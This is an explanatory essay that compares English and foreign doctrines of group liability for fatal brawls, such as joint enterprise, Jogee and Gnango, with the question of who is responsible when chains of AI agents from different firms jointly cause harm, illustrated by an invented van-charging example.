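# Group liability for a fatal brawl and responsibility for harm caused by several AI agents

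## What is being compared?

Group liability is a set of legal rules that hold several people responsible for one harm. In criminal law, these rules let courts convict people who took different parts in a single crime, which English lawyers call joint enterprise. In civil law, they determine which of several wrongdoers must pay the victim, and how much. Lawyers developed these rules for people and companies, but now have to consider AI agents as well. These are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or running code, with little human direction. One firm's agents increasingly pass work to another firm's agents, so their joint work can cause harm with no obvious culprit. It is an open question whether rules made for a group of attackers suit a chain of AI agents.

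### Two examples

Five people attack a man outside a bar. They punch and kick him, one of them stabs him, and he dies of the wound. Witnesses saw a confused scrum, and none of them can say who held the knife. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, works through a similar case in *Secondary Liability*, its guidance on crimes with several participants. In that example, a chase between two groups ends with a stab wound to the heart. Some of the pursuers carry knives, others do not, and it is unclear who did the stabbing.

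In the other example, nobody means any harm. A user who runs a delivery business asks firm X's AI agent to get forty electric vans charged by morning, as cheaply as possible. X's agent hands the timetable to firm Y's agent, which finds that electricity is cheapest at one o'clock and schedules all forty vans to start then. Y's agent then calls firm Z's agent, which controls the chargers and sets them to full power. Charging all forty vans on low power, or ten at a time on full power, would have done no harm, but forty on full power overload the supply to the whole street. The freezers in a neighbouring warehouse fail, and medicines worth £900,000 spoil. The owner of the medicines has never dealt with the user or any of the firms. An engineer who checked either the timetable or the charger setting on its own would find nothing wrong with it.

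The vans are invented, but the chain of agents follows one that Srinivasan describes on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. Company X's agent hands off to company Y's, which calls company Z's, and the harm emerges from their interaction and cannot be found in any one agent's output. No human picks the combination of agents in such a chain, because the first agent selects the next while the task is running.

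The technical means for this already exist. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes Agent2Agent (A2A) as an open standard that lets agents from different companies find one another and delegate tasks. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026 and that several industries were using it in live systems.

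### AI agents and the firms behind them

A chatbot produces text when asked, while an agent also takes actions. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes this as the difference between "copilots" and "autopilots".

Most current agents are language models inside a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, breaks the loop into steps: the system plans how to advance the task, acts with its tools, observes the result, and repeats. The language model produces the plan. Software around the model turns its output into actions, feeds the results back in, and may hold some actions until a person approves them. In the van example, Y's agent would have looked up prices, drafted a timetable, called Z's agent and read the reply, perhaps within seconds and without anyone looking at any of it.

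*When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), written for Australian businesses, defines a multi-agent system as two or more AI agents that interact, communicate or coordinate as they work on connected tasks. One firm may have designed them as a team, or they may have met on an open network. Reid and colleagues sort these systems by who governs them. At one end, a single organisation runs every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. In the middle, several organisations let their agents meet under agreed rules. At the other end, agents deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet, with no common authority. The van example could belong in the middle or at the far end, depending on whether X, Y and Z had signed up to shared rules. Either way, it illustrates Solomon's point that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system.

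Three roles recur in legal writing about AI. The developer is the firm that builds an AI system, the deployer is the firm that offers it or runs it in its business, and the user is the person who gives it a task. In the van example, X, Y and Z are each both developer and deployer of their own agent, and the delivery business is the user. Real supply chains are often longer. The Law Commission reviews the law of England and Wales, and its *AI and the Law* (2025) describes how one firm may collect the training data, another train the model, a third adapt it to a particular job, a fourth write the software around it and a fifth sell the result, with each firm possibly in a different country.

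### Criminal courts and civil courts

Three questions determine how far the brawl can serve as a model for the vans: who caused the harm, who intended what, and who can be a defendant. Criminal and civil courts approach all three differently because they have different aims.

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes someone to establish guilt and punish it. In a civil case, the person who suffered the loss sues, usually for compensation. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities. The same event can lead to both kinds of case. The state may prosecute the attackers outside the bar, and the dead man's family may also sue them. The owner of the medicines will mostly want to recover the £900,000.

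If the evidence points equally at all five attackers, each has a 20% chance of being the stabber. That is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt and also below the civil standard, which requires more than 50%, so the difference between the standards does not by itself help either a claimant or a prosecutor. A court that could hold only the stabber liable would have to let all five go, even though it knew that one of them did it. Group liability can avoid this problem by making something other than holding the knife sufficient for liability.

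Criminal and civil law differ in what counts as "enough" and in the result. Each convicted attacker receives his own sentence, whereas a civil court has a single sum to allocate. Under joint and several liability, the stranger could recover the whole £900,000 from any one of the firms found liable.

### Who caused the harm?

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, which is called the but-for test. Whoever stabbed the man meets this test, since the man would otherwise be alive. The test is harder to apply to the other four attackers, because nobody can know whether the stabber would still have attacked if one of them had been absent.

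More than one cause can meet the test. In a murder case the defendant's act must be a substantial cause of the death, but according to the CPS's *Homicide* guidance it need not be the only or main cause. Even when an act meets the test, the Law Commission explains, the harm must also have been a reasonably foreseeable result of it, and a defendant can argue that an unconnected later event broke the chain between act and harm. A firm might argue that it could not have foreseen such an unexpected output from its agent.

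That argument is weaker than it sounds, at least in negligence, the civil claim for harm done through lack of reasonable care. The Law Commission points out that even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and that the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. Its example is a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover, although the makers had tested it thoroughly and it had never hurt anyone. It was still foreseeable that a machine moving around a home might somehow hurt a child. But the makers might still avoid liability, because they had taken every reasonable precaution and so had not breached any duty.

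With a complete record, the van example would easily pass the but-for test. The medicines would have survived if either the one o'clock timetable or the full-power setting had been absent, so both steps were causes, even though either would have been harmless without the other. But the stranger may have no such record. Srinivasan reports that exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct. The stranger would then have spoiled medicines and three firms, each pointing to an ordinary-looking output.

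Even a perfect log would show only what the agents did. A court has to connect the loss to a person, so it would ask whether the medicines would have survived but for something Y did wrong in building, testing or running its agent. The agent's timetable can be a cause of the loss even if Y was not careless.

### Who intended what?

A criminal offence normally requires an act, sometimes with a particular result such as a death, and a mental element (intention, knowledge or recklessness). Murder and manslaughter both involve killing a person, but in the brawl they differ in the mental element. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm (really serious injury). Someone who joins in a beating and means only to bruise the victim, but causes his death, may be guilty of manslaughter, because he did something unlawful that carried an obvious danger of some harm. The mental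 element is different from motive, which the prosecution does not have to prove.

In a group, the act and the mental element can come apart. The stabber is the principal, the person who carries out the offence. An accessory is a person who helps or encourages the principal and is convicted of the same offence. Hughes and Toulson (2016), in *R v Jogee*, the leading judgment of the UK Supreme Court on the subject, use the example of a bank robbery: the accessory who keeps guard outside is as guilty of it as the principal who goes in with a shotgun. Each of the five attackers had a mind of his own, and a jury can ask what was in it, even if all it has to go on is what he did and said that night. (Agency law uses "principal" in an unrelated sense, for the person or firm that an agent acts for.)

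The question of intention is awkward to apply to the vans. On the facts given, the user wanted cheap electricity and nobody at X, Y or Z had ever heard of the medicines. The words used to describe the agents, such as "plan", "negotiate" and sometimes "collude", seem to supply the missing intention. Reid and colleagues use these words too, but warn that by "plans" they mean that a system produces outputs people would associate with planning if they came from a human. They do not mean to imply human-like understanding or intent. A log in which an agent "decided" to run the chargers at full power is therefore a description of behaviour, and a further argument is needed to establish a mental element. In any case, the Law Commission is clear that under present law a court must look for knowledge or intention in the relevant person, and that the AI system's own "knowledge" is irrelevant.

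Civil liability often doesn't require intention. Some civil claims require a particular state of mind, but negligence does not. To prove negligence, the stranger would have to show that a defendant owed a duty to take care, broke that duty, and caused the loss by doing so.

### Who can be a defendant?

Only a legal person can be a defendant. Legal persons include human beings, companies and other bodies that can hold rights and duties. AI systems are not legal persons, so the Law Commission concludes that nobody can sue or prosecute one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from the same position in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, responsibility has to be allocated among persons because the AI system cannot bear it.

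In the brawl, the five attackers are also the five possible defendants. But in the van example, the three AI agents that took the steps that spoiled the medicines cannot be defendants. The user and firms X, Y and Z can be, though the firms' staff may all have been asleep at the time. "Joint liability for AI agents" could refer to either group. Holding the agents themselves liable would require a change in the law and some way for software to pay damages, while the people and firms behind them are the kind of defendants that courts deal with every day.

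The two groups may also differ in size, so a court can infer very little about the number of parties from the number of agents. An agent generally acts for a legal person, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the other agents it deals with may act for the same person or for a different one. If X had built and run all three agents, there would be only one firm behind them, and nobody except the user could share X's liability. If X, Y and Z had all built their agents on a model from a fourth firm, that firm might also be a defendant, although it had no agent in the chain.

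One proposal is to treat a collection of agents as a unit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites company law as a precedent, because the law can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. The precedent shows that a group can be a defendant, but a company can be one because legislation gave it a separate existence and it has a name, a registered address and usually some money. Three agents that came together for one night to charge vans have none of these.

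The people behind the agents are also less connected to one another than the attackers were. The five outside the bar could see one another, but Srinivasan observes that a deployer may not know which other agents were called on its behalf. X might not learn of Z until the stranger's lawyers write to both. On platforms where agents from many sources interact, the group could be far larger. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers an agent that learns a harmful strategy by interacting with thousands of others, each with its own developer and user, and concludes that the harm may not be traceable to any one person's choices.

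## How can everyone in a brawl be guilty of murder when one person struck the fatal blow?

Only one of the five people outside the bar held the knife. English law can convict the others because someone who helps or encourages a crime can be guilty of it too. Under section 8 of the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, people who "aid, abet, counsel or procure" an indictable offence (one that a jury can try) can be tried and punished as principal offenders. The Act simplified the procedure for prosecuting accessories, but the rule is older, and judges made most of it. In *R v Jogee*, the modern statement of the rule, Hughes and Toulson explain that the prosecution must prove both what an accessory did and what he had in mind when he did it.

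### What the accessory did

The conduct element is help or encouragement, which can take almost any form. Handing over the knife counts, and so does blocking the victim's way out or shouting. Adding to the numbers on one side also counts, because most people are bolder in a group. Neither presence nor friendship with the attacker is enough by itself. A jury may treat either as evidence that a defendant gave support, but it may also conclude that he just stood there.

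The prosecution does not have to prove that the support made any difference. It must prove that the stab wound killed the man, but not that the stabber would have held back if nobody had shouted. This departs greatly from the but-for test. If ten people urge a man on, he would probably have gone ahead even if any one of them had stayed silent, so applying that test to each supporter would acquit all ten. Hughes and Toulson point out that it would often be impossible to prove that one supporter among many had an effect.

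This liability has a limit, because encouragement can lose its effect before the crime is committed. In *Hyde* (1672), three men rode out together to rob on the highway. One left the others at Hounslow and never rejoined them. The other two committed a robbery about three miles away later that day, and he was not guilty of it. The jury decides whether someone's help was too remote in time, place or circumstances, which is a question of degree.

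### What the accessory intended

Because so little conduct is enough, guilt depends mainly on the mental element. An accessory must intend to help or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it a crime. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum and took the extra money in advance. Two partners in the law firm that handled the sale had helped it go through, but the court quashed their convictions because they did not know about the extra payment that made it illegal. A firm whose AI agent carries out one ordinary-looking step in a harmful chain could usually raise the same defence.

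When a crime requires a particular intention, the accessory must intend to help the principal act with that intention. Hughes and Toulson give the example of someone who encourages a friend to borrow a bicycle without permission and return it after use. If the friend keeps the bicycle, he is guilty of theft, but the person who encouraged him is guilty only of the lesser offence of taking it without permission, because he did not encourage the friend to keep it.

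A person can intend to help with a crime without wanting its result. A man who sells a gun to someone with no lawful use for it may not care whether the buyer fires it, but he can still intend to give the buyer the means to commit a crime. The accessory also does not need to know exactly which crime will follow. In *Maxwell* (1978), a member of the Ulster Volunteer Force, a paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, guided a carload of men to a country inn. He knew that they planned a violent attack but did not know whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that he knew enough to be guilty as an accessory.

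An intention can also be conditional. Armed bank robbers no doubt hope the staff will hand over the money, but a jury may find that they all intended to shoot if anyone resisted. Similarly, a group of young men who confront their rivals may hope the others will back down, but still intend to injure them badly if they don't.

In a sudden brawl, there is often too little evidence for a jury to find even an unspoken agreement between the attackers. But a person who joins a group that he realises is out to cause serious injury can be guilty of murder without any plan or agreement, because a jury may infer that he meant to help the group cause that injury.

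### Why foresight is no longer enough

For about thirty years, English courts convicted some people of murder without requiring proof of intention. This began with *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), an appeal from Hong Kong to the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories. Three men armed with knives had gone to a flat to get money from a man there, who died of stab wounds. The court could have upheld their murder convictions on the ordinary ground that their plan included using the knives if he resisted, but it laid down a wider rule. When two people set out to commit one crime and one of them commits a second along the way, the other is also guilty of the second if he foresaw that it might happen and carried on.

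The foresight rule had severe consequences in murder cases. An attacker might mean only to bruise the victim, but know that a friend had a knife and realise that the friend might use it. If the friend did, the attacker was guilty of murder, even if he had hoped that the knife would not be used. The law therefore required a lesser mental state for the helper than for the killer, who still needed the full intention for murder.

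The House of Lords recognised this anomaly when it confirmed the rule in *Powell and English* in the late 1990s, but thought that public policy outweighed it. Lord Steyn argued that joint crimes escalate too easily into worse ones, and that requiring proof of an accessory's intention would make the law much less useful because intention is so hard to prove. Lord Hutton added that a robber's accomplice has time to think beforehand, whereas the gunman may have to decide in an instant whether to fire at a guard.

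In *Jogee*, Hughes and Toulson answered these arguments. Under the older law, an accomplice who lacked the intention for murder would still have been guilty of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence. Nobody had produced objective evidence that the older law failed to protect the public. The gunman also had time to think when he chose to bring a gun, and young people who see their friends fighting in a bar may have no time to think before deciding whether to join in.

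They also found that the Privy Council had misread some of the earlier cases and overlooked others. Elsewhere in criminal law, foresight of a result is evidence from which a jury may infer intention, and in 2007 Parliament had expressly stated that foreseeability alone does not prove an intention to encourage or assist crime. The foresight rule had extended murder to cases that should have been manslaughter, and it had produced a large number of appeals. The court abolished the rule and restored intention as the test.

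*Jogee* changed less in practice than this might suggest. Foresight is still evidence of intention, and sometimes strong evidence. If a jury is sure that a defendant joined in one crime and must have foreseen that a companion might well commit a worse one, it may conclude that he intended the worse crime to happen if the occasion arose. The ruling also did not automatically reopen old cases. Someone convicted under the foresight rule whose time to appeal has run out needs exceptional permission to appeal and must show that he has suffered a substantial injustice.

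Jogee's own case fits this pattern. He stood outside a house in Leicester in the early hours, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement to a friend, who stabbed a man in the hallway. His barrister argued that he was not guilty even of manslaughter, but the judges called that argument hopeless. They thought a properly directed jury could still have convicted him of murder. At a retrial later in 2016, a jury convicted him of manslaughter.

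### Sorting the five attackers

Suppose a camera recorded the whole brawl outside the bar, everybody's intentions are clear, and the witnesses who counted five attackers were wrong about one of the five.

| Person | What he did | What he intended | Guilty of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Stabbed the man | To injure him really seriously | Murder, as principal |
| Ben | Kicked him in the head, not knowing about the knife | To injure him really seriously | Murder, as accessory |
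| Carl | Blocked his way out and urged the others on, but never touched him | To help the others injure him really seriously if he fought back | Murder, as accessory, once the man fights back |
| Dan | Punched him twice | To bruise him | Manslaughter |
| Evan | Pushed into the scrum to drag his friends away | To stop the fight | Nothing |

Ben's ignorance of the knife would once have given him a good defence. In *Powell and English*, fifteen-year-old English attacked a police sergeant with a wooden post, and his companion then drew a knife and killed the sergeant. The House of Lords quashed English's murder conviction because he might not have known about the knife and because it considered stabbing fundamentally different from beating with a post. Under *Jogee*, what Ben knew about weapons is only evidence of what he intended. The use of a knife does not change the fact that he meant to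 help inflict really serious injury.

Dan is guilty of manslaughter even if he never realised that anyone might get hurt, provided all sober and reasonable people would have seen a risk of some harm. The victim need not be the person the defendant was fighting. In *Wesley Smith* (1963), the defendant was outside a pub throwing bricks at it when a companion inside stabbed the barman with a knife that Smith knew he carried. The jury acquitted Smith of murder and convicted him of manslaughter. A murder conviction carries a mandatory life sentence, while the judge in a manslaughter case can choose a much shorter one.

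Dan's best hope of avoiding a manslaughter conviction is the exception for an "overwhelming supervening act". It applies if the attacker did something that nobody in Dan's position could have contemplated, and that reduced Dan's own part to mere background. In *Anderson and Morris* (1966), Morris took part in an attack on a man, and Anderson killed the victim with a knife that Morris knew nothing about. The appeal court quashed Morris's manslaughter conviction. But Hughes and Toulson suggested that this was a charitable view of the facts, and a knife is foreseeable in a street fight. Dan would have a better argument if Adam had fetched a car and driven it into the crowd.

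Simester and Stark argue in *Overwhelming Supervening Acts* that the exception should be abolished. They see it as a relic of the "fundamental difference" rule that cleared English of murder, which courts needed only to soften the old foresight rule. Now that an accessory must intend to help with the crime itself, they see no place for the exception or for a newer "escalation" doctrine that grew out of it.

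Members of a group can be guilty of different offences for the same killings. At a 2023 trial in Leicester, described in the Court of Appeal's *R v Natasha Akhtar and others* (2026), the jury convicted four defendants of two murders. It acquitted three others of those murders but convicted them of manslaughter.

If there were no camera and nobody could tell who held the knife, accessory liability would still allow a conviction. If the jury is sure that Ben took part, and that he meant the man to suffer really serious injury, he is guilty of murder whether he stabbed the man or helped the person who did. The jurors need not agree on which. In *Giannetto* (1997), the prosecution could not say whether a man had killed his wife himself or arranged for someone else to do it. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction because he was guilty either way.

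The rule lets a jury convict without knowing who struck the fatal blow, but the prosecution must still prove who took part and what each person intended. If the jury cannot tell Ben's kicks from Dan's punches, it cannot convict either of murder, although both are guilty of manslaughter. Adam might also avoid a murder conviction, since the jury might be unable to tell him from Dan. If a defendant may have been the one pulling people away, the jury must acquit him.

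### When the people involved are rivals

The attackers in these examples are on the same side, but AI agents that belong to different firms may bargain with one another or compete for the same customers. Cases about rivals could therefore be a better guide to these agents than cases about gangs.

In *Swindall and Osborne* (1846), two men raced their carts along a public road, and one of the carts ran over and killed a pedestrian. The evidence did not establish whose cart it was. This did not matter to the court, and both men were guilty of manslaughter. Although they were competing, both wanted the race, and each had encouraged the other to drive dangerously. Neither had to intend any harm, because the charge was manslaughter rather than murder.

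The Supreme Court took the idea much further in *R v Gnango* (2011). In October 2007, Magda Pniewska, a 26-year-old care worker, was walking home through a car park in south London where Armel Gnango, 17, was exchanging shots with a man known at the trial only as Bandana Man. Bandana Man shot at Gnango, but the bullet hit Pniewska in the head and killed her. The police arrested the man they believed had fired it, but prosecutors never charged him. The jury convicted Gnango of murdering Pniewska.

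The legal argument for this result starts with Bandana Man, who intended to kill Gnango or injure him seriously. Under the doctrine of transferred malice, a person who means to kill one victim and accidentally kills another is guilty of murder. Bandana Man was therefore guilty of murder when his bullet killed Pniewska. By agreeing to a gunfight, Gnango had encouraged him to shoot, which made Gnango an accessory to an attempt on his own life. Transferred malice applied to Gnango as well, so he was also guilty of murdering Pniewska.

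The Court of Appeal had rejected this conclusion. It reasoned that people who fight each other ordinarily have opposite purposes, since each wants to hit the other and avoid being hit. The Supreme Court restored the conviction by six votes to one. The majority compared the gunfight to a duel, in which the opponents want different outcomes but agree to shoot and be shot at. They thought the jury must have found such an agreement, which the two men could have made spontaneously when they saw each other. Lord Brown and Lord Clarke preferred to call Gnango a principal in an agreed gunfight, but both views required the agreement. The majority also thought the result just, because luck determined which gunman fired the fatal shot. Lord Brown believed the public would be appalled if only one of them were guilty.

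The verdict depends on whether there was an agreement, and the case for one is shaky. The trial judge had ruled that Gnango might have provoked Bandana Man to shoot but had not encouraged him. Lord Dyson, who voted with the majority, accepted that this distinction matters and admitted considerable anxiety about the verdict. Lord Kerr dissented. According to the Supreme Court's press summary, he thought that even an agreement to shoot and be shot at does not necessarily involve an intention to encourage the other person to shoot. That is a good point, because a gunman usually doesn't want his opponent to shoot at him.

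The majority had rejected the foresight rule as a basis for Gnango's guilt, so *Jogee* did not remove the ground of the decision when it abolished that rule. Together, *Gnango* and *Swindall and Osborne* mean that rivals can be accomplices if they have agreed to the dangerous contest itself, but not if they merely react to each other. Two trading agents that drive down a price because each responds to the other's sales would resemble gunmen who return fire without having agreed to a fight. The agents in the van example were not competing, and nobody behind them had agreed to overload anything.

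Lord Clarke suggested that, even without an agreement, Gnango's shots might have caused Pniewska's death by leading Bandana Man to shoot back. He relied on *Pagett* (1983), in which a man who fired at police officers while using a girl as a shield was guilty of manslaughter after the officers fired back and killed her. Lord Dyson replied that Bandana Man's shot was probably a free, deliberate and informed act, which normally breaks the chain of causation. The Supreme Court left the point undecided because nobody had put it to the jury. This causation argument may be a more promising comparison for AI agents than the duel, since it concerns one party's predictable reaction to another and requires no shared purpose. It is also doubtful whether an automated reply would count as anyone's free act.

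### Common intention and common purpose abroad

Other countries have different rules. India has two, which its new criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, took over from the colonial code of 1860. Under one of them, when several people commit a criminal act to further their common intention, each is liable as if he had done it alone. The Privy Council applied this rule strictly in *Barendra Kumar Ghosh* (1925), after a group of armed robbers killed a postmaster. Ghosh claimed that he had only stood outside, but the judges held that he would still be liable if he was there to further the common intention.

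In *Mahbub Shah* (1945), however, the Privy Council held that a common intention requires more than several people having the same intention. Two men had come to a relative's aid with guns during a quarrel, and one of them shot a man dead. The court acquitted the other of murder because nothing proved that they had acted in concert. This distinction would count against an argument that AI agents share an intention because their developers gave them similar goals.

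The other Indian rule applies to an unlawful assembly, which needs at least five members and a common object of a kind that the code lists, such as committing an offence. If one member commits an offence in pursuit of that object, or one that the members knew was likely, every member is guilty of it. Five people were outside the bar, but Evan was there to stop the fight, which leaves too few for the rule to apply. In a larger group, someone like Dan could be guilty of murder because he belonged to the assembly and knew that a killing was likely, even without the act of help or the intention that English law requires.

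South African courts use a doctrine called common purpose. In *Safatsa* (1988), the appeal court upheld murder convictions against six people, the Sharpeville Six, after a crowd killed a deputy mayor, even though there was no proof that each of them had helped cause his death. A year later, in *Mgedezi*, the same court set out what the prosecution must prove when there was no prior agreement. The defendant must have been present, known of the assault, intended to make common cause with the attackers, and shown this by some act of his own. He must also have had the mental element for murder, but in South Africa it is enough that he foresaw the victim might die and went ahead regardless.

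South Africa's Constitutional Court upheld the common purpose doctrine in *Thebus* (2003). It accepted that the doctrine removes the need to prove that each defendant caused the death, and considered this justified by the difficulty of dealing with group crime. A South African court could therefore convict Dan of murder if he threw his punches in support of the attack while foreseeing that Adam might kill. In England after *Jogee*, that foresight would only be evidence against him. Australia has also kept a version of the foresight rule, and later in 2016 its highest court declined to follow *Jogee*.

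### Is it fair to convict the helpers?

Hughes and Toulson justify accessory liability on the ground that a helper shares in both the act and the blame, because he has contributed to the crime and done so on purpose. Without a rule of this kind, a gang leader who paid for a killing and stayed at home could not be guilty of the murder. Even the Howard League (2026), a penal reform charity that campaigns against the present law, accepts that joint enterprise has its place. It objects to how little can count as encouragement, and to the life sentences given to people who were only marginally involved.

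The charity says it is in touch with prisoners serving life for murder who were not there when the victim died, and with others who had tried to calm things down. Absence is not a defence in itself, since a person who supplied the gun can be guilty even if they were miles away. The cases of those who say they tried to calm things down are more troubling. They claim to have been in Evan's position, and if they are right, a jury mistook an attempt to stop the violence for support. The courts did not accept their accounts, but a jury could make that mistake under a rule that allows presence to be evidence of encouragement, and encouragement to be evidence of intention.

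The most recent official figures come from the Crown Prosecution Service's monitoring scheme, which the Howard League summarised in September 2026. In 2025-26, prosecutors brought 188 joint enterprise cases of homicide or attempted homicide against 538 defendants, nearly three per case. Most defendants were under 25, and almost one in five were children. Black people made up 17.7% of defendants, more than four times their 4.0% share of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census. Asian people made up 12.8% of defendants and 9.3% of the population.

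The CPS had no recorded ethnicity for just over 20% of the defendants. If the 17.7% is a share of all 538, the Black share of those whose ethnicity is known would be about 22%. The census figure covers people of all ages, but most of the defendants were young, and younger people in England and Wales are more ethnically mixed. Accounting for age narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it. The Justice Gap, an online magazine about law, reported 168 cases and 511 defendants in the previous year, and 25% of those defendants were Black. The apparent fall could be real, or it could come from gaps in the records or differences in how the two reports counted.

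In April, the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies (2026), a research charity, published *Joint Enterprise: A view over time* with APPEAL, a charity that works on miscarriages of justice. Home Office and CPS data used in the report show that, over two decades, Black people made up about 25% of the defendants in homicide cases with four or more defendants. In a bulletin, the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies (2026) adds that Black people are more likely than white people to be arrested, prosecuted and convicted throughout the justice system. Joint enterprise therefore does not explain all of the disparity in group cases, and how much the rule adds cannot be determined from these figures.

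Group prosecutions have also become more common. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *New report calls for reform of joint enterprise laws* records a rise in homicide cases with three or more defendants from 18 in 1984 to 54 in 2024. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Joint Enterprise laws and their disproportionate impact on children over time* (2026) reports that their share of all homicide cases rose from 3% in the early 1980s to nearly 10%. *Jogee* did not end large group trials. It is harder to tell whether it changed their outcomes, because counting defendants does not separate those who struck the victim from those who only encouraged someone else. The Howard League makes a similar complaint about the 2025-26 data, which do not show how many of the children were accessories.

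Prosecutors reply that the law does not punish people for who they associate with. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) stresses that a person who helps with a homicide must have had the relevant intent. In its *CPS Joint Enterprise National Monitoring Scheme 2024-25*, it describes these prosecutions as among its most rigorously monitored, and it has appointed a lead prosecutor for them in each region. The CPS also accepts that racial disparities can damage public confidence, and it uses local panels to scrutinise them.

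The reply is correct about the law, since *Jogee* explicitly rejected guilt by association. It does not fully answer the criticism, which concerns the evidence from which juries infer intention. Better supervision may keep weak cases out of court, but juries will still have to judge what a teenager intended by standing in a crowd. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies wants a clearer and narrower test for accessories, and fuller explanations from prosecutors of what each defendant did and intended. It also proposes a separate sentencing framework for accessories. Under the present law, Carl, who never touched the victim, must receive a life sentence, as must Adam, although the judge can set a shorter minimum term for Carl.

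## Which criminal rules need no shared intention to kill?

An English jury can convict Carl of murder only if it is sure that he meant to help cause really serious injury. Some rules require less. Michael Foster, an English judge, wrote in 1762 that when people join for an unlawful purpose, the law treats a fatal blow by one of them as a blow by everyone present and supporting him. Dyson, in *Principals without Distinction*, thinks the most likely explanation for this fiction is that judges wanted to get round old procedural rules, such as one that barred them from trying an accessory before the principal was convicted.

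Courts in Germany, Japan and many American states, but no longer in England, can punish someone for his part in a fatal attack without proof that he struck the fatal blow or wanted anyone to die. The penalties range from a fine to life imprisonment, or death in some American states.

### Taking part in a brawl

Section 231 of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence to take part in a brawl, or in an attack by several people, if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison.

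Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2022) defines a brawl as a fight with violence on both sides in which more than two people take an active part. An attack by several people needs only two attackers, as long as they act together against the same target with the same hostile purpose. The beating outside the bar would therefore count as such an attack even if the victim never hit back.

Under the prevailing view, even people who shout encouragement or keep rescuers away count as participants, but someone who merely shields himself from blows does not, according to *Lösungsskizze Fall 16*, a model answer for law students. The defendant must intend to take part. Kunovic, Wache and Zieten (2025) point out in *Prüfungsschemata Körperverletzungsdelikte*, a handout for a course at the University of Freiburg, that he need not intend the death or injury. A prosecutor would therefore have to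 prove that Carl meant to join the attack, but not how badly he wanted the man hurt.

German lawyers call the death an "objective condition of punishability". The court must find that the death happened, but nobody in the fight needs to have intended it or been careless about it. The death need not even result from a crime, so if the man outside the bar had killed Adam in lawful self-defence, Ben, Carl and Dan could still be guilty under section 231.

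Prosecutors must prove that the fight as a whole caused the death or injury, which they failed to do in the 2022 case. Two brothers had stolen marijuana from a man in a hostel for asylum seekers. Another man chased them and beat one of the brothers, who had fallen over. A fight between five or six people then broke out in the street. The injured brother's head injuries were so severe that he can no longer communicate, but the trial court could not establish who caused them or when. They might have come from the earlier beating by one man, which was neither a brawl nor an attack by several people. The BGH therefore removed the brawling offence from both defendants' convictions but left their convictions for dangerous bodily harm in place.

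Leaving early is usually no defence. Since 1960 the BGH has held that someone who joins a fight and then leaves is still punishable if a person dies later in the same fight, since he may have helped to create a danger that continued after he left. Herzog and Laibach (2025), in *Der Fall des Monats im Strafrecht*, discuss an extreme case, with the facts slightly altered for teaching. A youth lured a former member of his group to a school and left, as planned, before the others began to beat the victim. One of them stabbed the victim to death. The trial court still convicted the youth of taking part in the attack, and the prosecution's appeal did not change that. But if so many people leave that only two are still fighting when one strikes the fatal blow, the fight is no longer a brawl, as Alpmann Schmidt's *Entscheidung des Monats* (2014) explains.

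Three years is a light maximum for an offence connected with a death. In Germany, murder carries a life sentence, and an intentional killing without the aggravating features of murder normally carries five to fifteen years. Bodily harm causing death normally carries three to fifteen years. An attacker who did not hold the knife can be guilty of this last offence, but only if the violence he agreed to already involved a specific danger of killing and he was at least negligent about the death.

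In the school case, two attackers had noticed that a third had a baton. Although neither knew about the knife, the BGH convicted them of the heavier offence because the ambush, the number of attackers and the baton made a deadly escalation likely. The youth who had left did not know about the baton and was not guilty of that offence. In 2021 the court had rejected such a conviction on similar facts, reasoning that a planned attack with a blunt weapon does not always carry the danger that someone will use a knife. Herzog and Laibach complain that the court does not clearly separate foreseeability from the specific danger that the offence requires. This dispute does not arise for the brawling offence, which requires neither foreseeability nor that specific danger.

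Switzerland has a similar offence, also with a three-year maximum. Article 133 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (Lawbrary) exempts anyone who acts only in self-defence or to separate the fighters. This would give Evan a very clear defence if the court believed him.

### Attackers who never joined forces

German law punishes a person for joining the fight, but Japanese law can hold him responsible for the injury itself. Article 207, in Japanese Law Translation's *Penal Code* (1907), applies when two or more people assault someone and nobody can tell who caused the injury, or how much of it each caused. The court treats them as joint offenders even though they did not act in concert.

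The leading decision came from the Supreme Court of Japan (2016). A customer in a bar could not pay his whole bill because of trouble with his credit card. Two staff members beat him by the lift for about twenty minutes and took him back inside. About forty minutes later he ran out, and another customer, acting on his own, stamped on him and kicked him repeatedly in the head. He died the next day from bleeding between the skull and the brain. Either attack could have caused the bleeding, and nobody could tell which had.

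The court explained that prosecutors must prove that each assault was dangerous enough to cause the injury, and that the assaults happened on the same occasion, in circumstances that looked from the outside like a joint attack. Each attacker is then responsible for the injury, and for the death if the victim dies of it, unless he proves that his own violence did not cause the injury.

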